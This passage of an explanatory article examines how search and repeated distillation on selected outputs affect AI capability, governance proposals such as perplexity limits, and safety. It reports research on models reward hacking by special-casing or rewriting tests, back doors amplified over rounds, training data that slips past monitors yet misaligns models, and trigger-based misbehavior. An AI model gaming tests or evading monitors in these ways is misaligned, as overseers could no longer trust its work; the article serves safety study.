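The mathematics result resembles the first row. A model trained on a lot of mathematical text already reaches many right answers occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes them frequent. A good drawing needs many parts in the right places. As training went on, Chen and colleagues' model learned to divide objects into smaller components, drawing a motorcycle with eight parts instead of four. Each independent sample has to get all the parts right at once. A loop like AlphaEvolve's could improve a drawing one part at a time and might need far fewer attempts, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

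The last column shows why the selector matters as much as the number of samples. A selector that works well when one answer in 100 is right is almost useless when only one in a million is right. Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, which is equivalent to having a perfect selector. A developer with a new mathematics problem has no answer key and may be unable to find the right answer among a thousand candidates. If the selector makes systematic errors, more samples can also make the result worse, as happens when best-of-N over-optimizes a reward model.

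Karan and Du (2025) avoid the need for a separate selector in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method samples from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution,

q(x) ∝ p(x)^α

where p(x) is the original probability of a whole answer x, and α is greater than 1. This makes likely answers more likely still. The method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and decides whether to keep the change by comparing the probabilities of the two versions.

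Sharpening whole answers differs from the usual practice of sharpening each word choice. Suppose an answer can start in two ways. The first has a probability of 0.6 and leads to ten equally likely endings, while the second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single ending. With α = 2, sharpening each choice separately raises the probability of the first start to 69%. Sharpening whole answers lowers it to 18%, because each of its ten answers has a probability of only 0.06. Sharpening whole answers therefore favors a start that leads to a single likely answer.

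Without changing the model's weights, Karan and Du report results close to those of reinforcement learning, and sometimes better, on tests of mathematics, programming and science. This suggests that reinforcement learning works partly by bringing out answers to which the model already assigns high probability. The method uses more computation per answer, and it favors answers the model is confident in, whether they are right or wrong. It also helps little with discoveries, where the model may assign a very low probability to the best solution.

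### Training a small guide for a frozen model

Several designs from 2026 divide the work between a model that developers train and a frozen model that produces the solutions. In *PACEvolve++*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an advisor to propose and choose ideas, while a stronger model wrote the code. When one small model does both jobs, a good idea can earn a low reward because the code failed. A single training step with 512 candidates may also use more compute than an entire efficient search with a frozen model.

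Guidance-TTT, the system of Jiang and colleagues, trains a guide with 8 or 14 billion weights. The guide reads a summary of an earlier solution and suggests a change in ordinary language. The frozen model, GLM-5.2, rewrites the program accordingly, and the program's score becomes the guide's reward. Experiments with the 8-billion-weight guide separate the contributions of the two models:

| Setup | Packing irregular pieces (higher is better) | GPU kernel, microseconds (lower is better) |
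|---|---|---|
| Trained guide, frozen GLM-5.2 | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Frozen guide, frozen GLM-5.2 | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Small model trained to write whole solutions | 41.63 | 9,665 |

Most of the performance comes from the large frozen model. Even with the guide frozen too, the system scored higher on the packing problem than TTT-Discover, which reached 83.72 by training gpt-oss-120b directly. Training the guide added seven points, enough to pass the best human score of 89.10. On the kernel, training the guide helped less than a small change to its prompt. Showing the guide two earlier solutions instead of one cut the kernel's time to 1,167 microseconds, but lowered the packing score to 82.12.

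With gpt-oss-120b as the frozen model, Guidance-TTT scored 83.19 on the packing problem, almost the same as training that model directly. Guidance-TTT cost about $120, while direct training cost $283.

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the trained model more control. A harness is the software around a language model, including its instructions, tools and limits. The researchers trained one copy of a 9-billion-weight model to write harnesses for a frozen copy. In each of 20 rounds, the trained copy wrote 32 harnesses, and the frozen copy used each one to search for better solutions. The reward was the improvement over the best earlier solution, divided by the remaining gap to a strong published result.

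In the circle-packing problem, the frozen model scored 1.478 with its original harness and 2.370 when an untrained copy revised the harness using earlier results. With a harness written by the trained copy, it reached the best known score of 2.636. Training beat revision by an untrained copy on 11 of 13 tasks. Liu and colleagues found that written memory beats training, but the results may have differed because the two teams compared different things. Ma and colleagues trained the model that organizes the search, and their untrained alternative didn't have the detailed strategy memory that Liu and colleagues used. Nobody has yet compared the best version of training with the best version of written memory.

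In both designs, ordinary code still selects the best solutions, but reinforcement learning on results also shapes the guide's weights. The guide therefore faces the same pressure toward reward hacking as any model trained this way. It could learn to suggest changes that exploit the evaluator, and the frozen model might carry them out. Ma and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding the evaluator's code from the tools the guide writes, cutting off the tools' network access and testing them in isolation.

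The designs have some safety advantages over training the large model. The component that learns from results is small, and it can affect the solutions only through instructions and code that people can read. But readable instructions can carry hidden signals, like the tone of the loan summaries in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. A guide trained against one frozen model could find similar signals.

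Ma and colleagues have some evidence that their harnesses did not rely heavily on such signals. When they gave the finished harnesses to five other models, each model's average score across 11 tasks rose, by between 1.2 and 13.4 points. Instructions that depended on one model's quirks would probably not have transferred so well. Testing a guide's instructions on a model it has never trained with could be a useful check in general.

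### Frozen models are rarely pure predictors

Most of these experiments used frozen models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, including gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5 and GLM-5.2. ThetaEvolve's small model had learned from the outputs of a model trained that way. Freezing a model prevents the search from adding new goals to its weights, but doesn't remove any that earlier training put there. The experiments measure what external search can add to a modern reasoning model, not how well it would work with a model trained only to predict.

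Experiments by Yue and colleagues on sample counts and by Karan and Du on sharpened sampling come closer to testing a predictor, because both start from models without reinforcement learning, but they mostly cover problems with short, known answers. An AlphaEvolve-style search with a pure predictor would be a more direct test. The predictor would probably start at a disadvantage, since the search needs a model that can follow instructions and make useful changes to long programs.

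Developers can also combine a heavily trained model with a selector that people can trust. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and the computer checked its proofs.

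A proof checker is about as transparent as a selector can be. It applies fixed rules to each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, even if the argument sounds convincing. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but after that they can rely on the theorem even if they don't trust the system that proved it. However, the checker checks only the finished proof and doesn't limit what a system does while searching for one.

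## Why developers train on selected outputs, and what could restrain them

A frozen model with external search repeats the search for every request. With best-of-16, the developer pays for sixteen answers each time and discards fifteen. Distillation moves this computation into training. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning in general as doing the search during training instead of for every input.

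A service that answers a million requests a day would have to generate 15 million extra answers daily to use best-of-16. If the developer instead trains the model on the best of 16 answers to each of 100,000 questions, it generates 1.6 million answers in total, fewer than the service would otherwise discard in three hours. The training takes additional compute, but only once.

The developer can then run best-of-16 on the new model and train on those selected outputs too. The effects of successive rounds multiply, so a few rounds can replace a search too large for anyone to run.

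### Eight rounds in place of four billion samples

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) present BOND (Best-of-N Distillation), a Google DeepMind method for training a model to produce in one attempt what best-of-N sampling would have picked. They observe that best-of-N sampling from a best-of-N model is equivalent to best-of-N² sampling from the original.

To see why, recall that an output's rank u is the share of the original model's outputs that the selector scores lower, and that the best of N draws ranks below u with probability u^N. If distillation is perfect, a single draw from the new model also ranks below u with probability u^N. The best of N draws from the new model then ranks below u with probability

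(u^N)^N = u^(N²)

After M rounds of distillation, the exponent is N^M, which is about 4.3 billion when N = 16 and M = 8. A developer with a frozen model would have to draw about 4.3 billion samples for every answer to match what the distilled model produces in one sample. The eight rounds of distillation require only 128 samples for each training question.

The same multiplication removes the cap on rare bad outputs. In a single round, best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, but M rounds can make it N^M times as likely. Suppose the original model writes a program with a hidden back door once in a billion attempts:

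| Rounds of best-of-16 | Equivalent number of samples | Highest possible rate of back doors | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 in a billion | 1.8 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.007% | 10.1 |
| 6 | 16.8 million | 1.7% | 15.6 |
| 7 | 268 million | 24% | 18.4 |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 99% | 21.2 |

A limit of 99% does not provide protection. Each round moves the model only 1.8 nats from its predecessor, so a developer who compares each model only with the previous one would see a series of modest changes. Testing can still give a warning, because at the highest possible rate, a million test samples would contain about four back doors after the third round and 66 after the fourth. But someone would have to recognize the back doors, which the selector has already failed to do.

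The worst case requires the selector to rank the back-doored program above almost everything else in every round. If the developer switched to a selector that ranked the program in the middle, one round would make the program about 2,000 times rarer, undoing almost three rounds of growth. The calculation therefore assumes that the developer uses the same selector throughout, or at least selectors that make the same mistake.

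It also assumes perfect distillation, which no real training run achieves. With 100,000 training questions, the first round produces 1.6 million samples, which almost certainly include no one-in-a-billion output. The training data then contains no example of the back door, so the back door might stay rare. But networks generalize from their training data. If the selected outputs include many small shortcuts, training on them could make related but more serious ones much more than 16 times as likely. The cap is guaranteed when selecting from a frozen model, but after distillation it holds only if the trained model closely matches the selected distribution.

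### How BOND works in practice

BOND combines supervised training on the winning outputs with reinforcement learning that rewards each output according to its rank. Both push the model toward the best-of-N distribution, so distilling a search and training on a reward are not sharply distinct here.

The practical version, J-BOND, uses the smallest possible search, best-of-2. For each prompt, the current model writes one answer and a slightly older copy of it writes two. Training makes the better of the older copy's answers more likely, and penalizes the current model's answer if it is worse than both. The older copy's weights gradually follow the current model's, so the answers used for comparison keep improving. In the ideal calculation, 32 rounds of best-of-2 would be equivalent to picking the best of 4.3 billion samples, the same number as for eight rounds of best-of-16.

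Sessa and colleagues tested the repeated method on a summarization task. Reward soon stopped rising in models that distilled best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 only once, but it kept rising in models that repeatedly distilled best-of-2 or best-of-4. They see it as an advantage that developers no longer have to choose N in advance. For safety this is a loss, because a fixed N limits how far selection can go.

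The J-BOND paper acknowledges that too large an N eventually over-optimizes the reward model, and repeated rounds reach a large N quickly. Most of its graphs show the reward model's own score, which can keep rising while real quality falls. But there is other evidence that the method worked, at least for the amount of training used. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train its openly released Gemma 1.1 models, and the larger one beat a comparable Mistral model on both safety and following instructions.

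Sessa and colleagues also conjecture that rewarding rank makes reward hacking less likely. The reward is roughly the natural logarithm of an answer's rank, so moving an answer from rank 0.1 to 0.2 raises the reward by 0.69, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by only 0.10. Training therefore pushes harder to avoid bad answers than to find exceptional ones. This argument is weaker for repeated rounds, because each round measures rank against a newer model. An answer at rank 0.99 for the original model falls to rank 0.85 after one perfect round of best-of-16, and to 0.08 after two. Training then pushes the model to avoid answers that were once exceptional, and the pressure toward higher scores continues.

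### The loop that mastered Go

AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), is the best-known example of alternating between search and training. The program started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. Before each move, a tree search ran 1,600 simulations, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

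After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, playing its preferred move without looking ahead, was rated 3,055. That gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But training had made the network, using a single pass per move, almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo was with extensive search. That version had beaten the European champion, and it needed the search to reach its rating of 3,144.

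Search was still needed at the end, when it added more than 2,000 points. The loop mainly helped by starting each new search with a better network. A search with the original random network would have stayed weak for any practical amount of computation.

Such a loop is unusually safe in Go because the rules determine who wins, so the program can't learn to exploit errors in the scoring. If a reward model trained on human opinions did the scoring, the loop would also amplify that model's mistakes in every round.

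### When training is cheaper than search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far extra training can reduce the search a program needs during play. Jones trained many programs similar to AlphaGo Zero to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much search.

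Suppose the original training cost $1 million. Ten times as much training would cost another $9 million and cut the cost of search by fourteen fifteenths, so it would save money if the search would otherwise have cost more than about $9.6 million over the system's lifetime. External search is therefore cheaper for a system that people rarely use, and further training is cheaper for one that millions use. The exact rate probably differs for language models, whose tasks vary much more than Hex, but the same comparison applies.

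Hard problems strengthen the case for training. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, finding a solution by independent sampling takes hundreds of thousands of attempts, even with a perfect selector. Three perfect rounds of training on best-of-16 outputs from similar problems would raise the success rate to about one in 245, provided that the improvement carried over, and a search of a few hundred samples would then have a good chance of success. The developer does best by alternating between search and training, as AlphaGo Zero did.

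A reasoning model whose searches are expensive may be worth more to its developer as a source of training data than as a product. A customer who buys a long search gets one answer, but if the developer runs the search internally, the solution can become a training example for the next model. The developer can also delete the dead ends from a successful attempt so that the next model learns a more direct route. The public might then see only the cheaper model trained on these examples.

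The weak point in this argument is the source of feedback, because nobody can test a business plan as reliably as a program or a formal proof. If another model judges its plans, repeated training may teach the new model to satisfy that judge without planning any better. Even in mathematics, a selector that checks only the final answer will keep solutions that reached it by faulty reasoning, and later models will train on the faulty steps.

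### Why developers prefer agents to tools

Gwern Branwen gave a more general version of the economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI only answers questions or makes predictions, and people decide what to do with the results. Branwen expects agents to displace such tools because waiting for people is slow and because a system trained on outcomes can also learn to think more effectively, for example by learning which data to study, which calculations to run and when to stop.

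Hand-written search procedures contain many such decisions. GenCorrect's designers decided how many programs to draw, how to group them and which results to show the model next. A trained model might learn to make these decisions better. OpenAI's o3 outscored an older system with a hand-built selection pipeline, which fits this prediction, though the two models also differed in other ways.

Developers have less reason to train a model when nobody will reuse what it learns. On single open problems, Liu and colleagues' frozen models with written memory did at least as well as trained ones. Developers recover the cost of training when the network answers many similar requests. Most commercial uses of AI consist of such requests, so a developer may keep optimization outside the weights for scientific discovery and still distill selected outputs into the models behind its everyday products.

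Toby Ord considered the consequences for policy in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord argues that they depend on how developers use inference, the computation a trained model uses to produce answers. If they use most of it to answer customers, the first human-level systems will be expensive to run, and rules based on training computation will miss much of what makes a system capable. If they use it inside the training process, the possible effects range from renewed progress through larger training runs to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model searches for better answers and its successor learns them.

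The N^M formula can make this seem faster than it is, because it measures only how highly the selector ranks an answer, not how much better the answer is. On a test that a model already passes, the 4.3-billionth sample adds nothing. The loop can keep improving a system only while better answers exist, the model sometimes produces them, and the selector ranks them higher.

### What developers and their rivals do

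For several years, developers have openly described training on selected outputs. In 2023, Meta reported training Llama 2 on whichever of several answers a reward model scored highest. The most detailed account is DeepSeek's 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with public weights.

DeepSeek first trained a model by reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers. It then had this model generate several solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones, except those that were hard to read, such as solutions that mixed languages. This produced about 600,000 examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing, and trained its original base model on the whole set. Another stage of reinforcement learning followed. Selection thus entered the weights through both stages of reinforcement learning and through the distillation between them.

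The same 800,000 examples also improved smaller models. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba on them, without reinforcement learning, and it solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model of that size, it solved only 47.0%. For small models, training on a stronger model's selected solutions was simpler and more effective.

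Later systems have also been trained on other models' outputs. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning and used their outputs to train one general model, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. Ficek and colleagues' contest model gained far more from training on another model's solutions than from the reinforcement learning that followed.

Copying a model's abilities doesn't require access to its weights. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a chatbot called Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. Generating the examples cost less than $500. A company that keeps optimization out of its own weights can't prevent a competitor from training on the answers it publishes. If an expensive external search chose those answers, the competitor can get part of the benefit of the search without running it.

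Developers can also train on selected outputs by accident. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question five times and posts the best reply is running a small best-of-N search, selecting by their own taste. If a developer later collects that post from the web, even a model trained only to predict learns from the selected output. The effect on any one model is probably small compared with deliberate distillation, but developers who want a pure predictor need to control their data as well as their training method.

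AI companies try to stop rivals from copying their models. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. When the company released its first reasoning model in 2024, it also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but it prevents outsiders from checking how the model reached an answer. Commercial protection can therefore limit the inspection that proponents of external search consider valuable.

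### A limit on predictive skill

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies hold back together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) measuring progress by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The measurement applies to the base model, before reinforcement learning or other fine-tuning.

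Pachocki argues that the techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Under the proposal, developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the publication the most important thing the company had released in a while. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up.

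The limit would affect companies more now than it would have a few years ago. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on text from its own code, and Mowshowitz notes that the sample was small. Ord has suggested that the change in speed may be an artifact of the measurement.

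The proposed perplexity limit would restrict the wrong kind of training if the goal is to keep optimization outside the network. It would restrict the training of predictors, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes as the easiest kind of model to keep free of dangerous goals, but leave developers free to train on selected outputs. Hudson's critic had argued for getting more out of a smaller model instead of waiting for a larger predictor, and the limit would push every company to do this.

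There is also a safety argument for limiting predictors themselves. A stronger predictor gives reinforcement learning more abilities to bring out, and companies would almost certainly apply reinforcement learning to it. Anyone who thinks developers will turn every predictor into an agent therefore has good reason to limit predictors.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

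First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's overall capability score:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
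| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds that OpenAI's base models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stay near GPT-4's perplexity, they could apparently have made most of that progress anyway.

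Second, developers could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training data for plausible reasons and got a worse perplexity as a side effect. Training a base model on many selected outputs could have this effect, since the model might solve more problems while predicting ordinary human text less accurately.

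Kaplan's most important remaining objection is that if companies agree to limit only the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which set tasks and reward the results. The company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If only 1% of 5,000 environments rewarded a shortcut, 50 of them would train the model to take it. A company in a hurry to build more environments would probably also check each one less carefully.

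Companies could respond to the limit by building better external search around their capped models, which the limit also permits. But external search requires extra computation for every request, and distillation can reduce that computation, so companies have a strong reason to train on whatever the search finds.

### How much a predictor limit would slow progress

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast AI could still improve under such a limit. The study covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that uses each model's release date and the log-perplexity of its base model to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

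Among models with equally good base predictors, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better prediction. At these rates, a gain of 20 points would take almost three years under a limit, instead of a year and a half.

Ivanov treats this as an upper bound on how much a limit could slow progress, and warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. The companies in the study could improve both their predictors and their later training. If they could improve only the later training, they would spend more on it, and progress would probably slow by less than half. However, the data can't rule out that later training would run out of possible improvements without better base models.

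Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build even more capable systems without crossing the limit. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better ways to train predictors without using those methods, so progress could jump if a company broke the agreement or somebody stole the discoveries. They still support the limit, because even a temporary slowdown is useful and companies could later extend the standard to other kinds of training. They would want an independent party to enforce it, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

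In their view, then, neglecting reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete but not harmful. That is reasonable if the limit mostly removes one source of progress. It is less convincing if, as Kaplan fears, the limit also changes how companies build the systems it still allows. A less capable system could be more dangerous if more of its ability came from training on flawed rewards.

### Rules that would cover selected outputs

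Training on selected outputs already counts toward one legal threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Act's explanatory text, this total includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. The developer of a model above the threshold has to test it and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't forbid training on selected outputs or treat it differently from other uses of computation. A developer who copied a competitor's published answers might count only its own computation and leave out the large amount used in the search that produced them.

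Terms of use like OpenAI's are even narrower, because they prohibit outsiders from distilling a company's models into competing ones but don't restrict the company itself. They are meant to protect a business, and would apply equally to safe and unsafe outputs.

Kaplan's alternative would restrain training on selected outputs indirectly. Besides loss, Kaplan wants companies to track the overall capability of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. A limit on any of these three measures would apply whether a model's abilities came from prediction or reinforcement learning, so a company couldn't avoid it by shifting effort from one to the other.

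The effect on external search would depend on how inspectors measured capability. If they tested a model together with the best available search software, developers would gain nothing by keeping the search outside the weights. If they tested the model alone, developers could stay under the limit by distilling less and searching more. The chess network of Schultz and colleagues rated about 2920 alone and 3210 with an external search. Under a limit of 3000 that applied only to networks, its developers could have kept the external search but could not have trained the full 290-point gain into the weights. Such a rule would favor keeping optimization outside the network, but it would do little to limit the capability of the whole system.

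A more direct rule could limit the number of rounds, or require developers to start each round from the original model instead of the previous winner. With best-of-16, the second option would keep the ideal amplification at 16 however many rounds the developer ran. Inspectors would need access to the training records to enforce either rule, because nobody can determine from a finished model how many rounds produced it. They would also have to define a round for methods like J-BOND, in which the selection standard changes slightly at every step.

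## Which safety benefits survive training on selected outputs

Repeated training on selected outputs removes the cap on rare bad outputs. A developer might accept that loss if the selector were good enough to remove every bad output from the training data, hoping that the new model would learn nothing bad and would give better answers without learning to search for them or acquiring goals. Both hopes have some support, but a dataset that looks clean doesn't guarantee either.

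### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

Even a perfect filter can fail if something pushed the model toward bad behavior while it was writing the data. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz, et al., 2025) mentions that such data can create a reward hacker despite perfect labels. The underlying experiment gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each had one wrong test case, so a program could pass all the tests only by treating that case as an exception. The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it did so in 28% of its answers.

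To remove these hacks, the researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected ones without hacks, and had a language model check for any that remained. They then searched by hand and found two or three more, which left 146 honest answers. Before training on these, they deleted the instruction to pass the tests, so the model learned to give such answers to the problem without that instruction.

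Afterwards, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers trained on the honest answers but left the instruction in place, the model hacked less, as one would expect.

The answers included the model's reasoning. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one problem, it had to write a program that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the correct output for 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to match the wrong test, but wrote the correct program.

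Several readers thought that these traces made the result much less surprising. Training strengthens the reasoning along with the answer, so a model that practices thinking about how to satisfy tests will do it more often, and its answers tend to follow its reasoning. The researchers drew the same conclusion. They had also trained other OpenAI models on the answers to test whether the answers carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. GPT-4o hacked more after this training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the instruction in place, so such a signal can't be the whole explanation.

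A multiple-choice version of the task produced the same effect. The researchers had not tried training on the programs without the reasoning, and two readers predicted that this would remove most of the effect.

The researchers doubt that this mechanism explains hacking in today's leading models. But developers often use a special prompt to get better outputs and then train the model to produce those outputs without the prompt, as porby proposed to do with 30,000 tokens of instructions. GenCorrect's prompts include the grader's scores, so a developer who trained a model on its winning programs and the reasoning behind them might also be training the model to think about the grader.

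### When one example in a hundred gets through

Most filters are far from perfect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters when a few bad outputs get through. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything, but the researchers can always check its answer against the original puzzle.

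The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, a common way to filter such data. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated. Successful cheats pass the tests, so the filter kept them all. They made up 1.2% of the filtered data, or about 187 examples.

The researchers trained smaller models on this data and then applied reinforcement learning, with the test result as the main reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models most affected:

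| Data from o4-mini used before reinforcement learning | Share of answers that cheat afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Close to zero |
| Every solution that passed the tests | 96% |
| Only solutions that really solved the puzzle | Close to zero |

Directly after distillation, the model almost never cheated, so a test at that point would have revealed little. Reinforcement learning then amplified what the model had learned from the 187 examples. But Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after the same training, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%.

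The exact check worked here, although perfect filtering had failed with GPT-4o-mini. This is probably because nobody had told o4-mini to cheat. OpenAI also released only summaries of o4-mini's reasoning, so the honest examples probably contained less thinking about the tests.

Distillation lets a developer check outputs much more carefully than reinforcement learning does. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a developer has to check a fixed dataset only once, whereas reinforcement learning on the true result requires an exact check of every new output. The check still has to be of the right kind, and nobody has such a check for a business plan or a long research report.

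Repeatedly training a model on outputs chosen by a faulty selector can also spread cheating to new tasks. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers ran 15 rounds of best-of-5 selection and training on tasks whose scoring rewarded flattery and similar faults. The model then cheated 2.6 times as often on four kinds of task it had not trained on. It also reasoned more about how somebody would evaluate the answer.

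### Traits that a filter can't see

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found another way for traits to pass between models, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. The second copy then named cats as its favorite animal more often than it had before this training. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models.

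Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. To save compute, researchers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In the open models they studied, subliminal learning appeared only with LoRA, and only for some sizes of the additional set. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% without that prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9%.

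This makes subliminal learning an unlikely route for most traits. It remains relevant because training a model on its own selected outputs meets the condition about shared origins. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose details OpenAI does not publish.

Data can also carry a bad influence in its visible content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still made a small research model misaligned.

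*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false statements written in two styles, only one of which misaligned the model. Two classifiers for harmful content each flagged at most 2.25% of any of these datasets, and neither could tell the styles apart. Both classifiers otherwise worked well, flagging between 76% and 99% of bad medical and financial advice. The misalignment came from something other than harmful content, so the classifiers did not detect its cause.

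If filtering fails, a developer might hope to correct the model with good data, and early results were encouraging. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that about 35 training steps on correct health information reduced a model's misaligned answers to 0.5%. In the same paper's experiments, misalignment appeared in tests only when bad examples made up at least a quarter of the data, but an internal sign of it was already present when they made up 5%.

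Later work found that correction can hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) first trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Misaligned answers to standard questions fell to 0.1%. When the prompt resembled the original coding data, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight questions.

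*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that mixing clean data with bad data from the start can even make the bad data more effective. In its experiments, the misbehavior was triggered by prompts containing the name "Michael". It peaked at a rate of 74.6% when the model that wrote the bad examples also wrote the clean ones, and at 33.6% when the original model wrote the clean ones. A developer therefore needs to know what each example contains, which model wrote it, and under what prompt.

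### Changing the prompt instead of the filter

The experiment on honest answers suggests running it in reverse as a remedy, which Azarbal and colleagues call recontextualization. Suppose a selector sometimes rewards lies. The developer asks the model to be honest, draws answers, and scores them with the faulty selector. Before training on the answers, the developer changes the prompt to one that tells the model to lie. Training on an honest answer then teaches the model to be honest even when a prompt invites it to lie, while training on a lie teaches it only to lie when asked. Like MONA, recontextualization leaves the faulty reward unchanged and changes what the model learns from it.

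One test used the kind of distillation that developers favor. Users asked for a piece of work and mentioned a crude measure of quality, such as the number of keywords. For each request, the researchers drew 50 answers from GPT-4.1-mini and trained the model on the one that scored highest on the measure. When they used the same prompt for generating the answers and training on them, the model learned to game the measure more, even if the prompt told it not to. When they instead changed the prompt before training, adding an instruction to overfit to the measure, the model gamed it less than it had originally.

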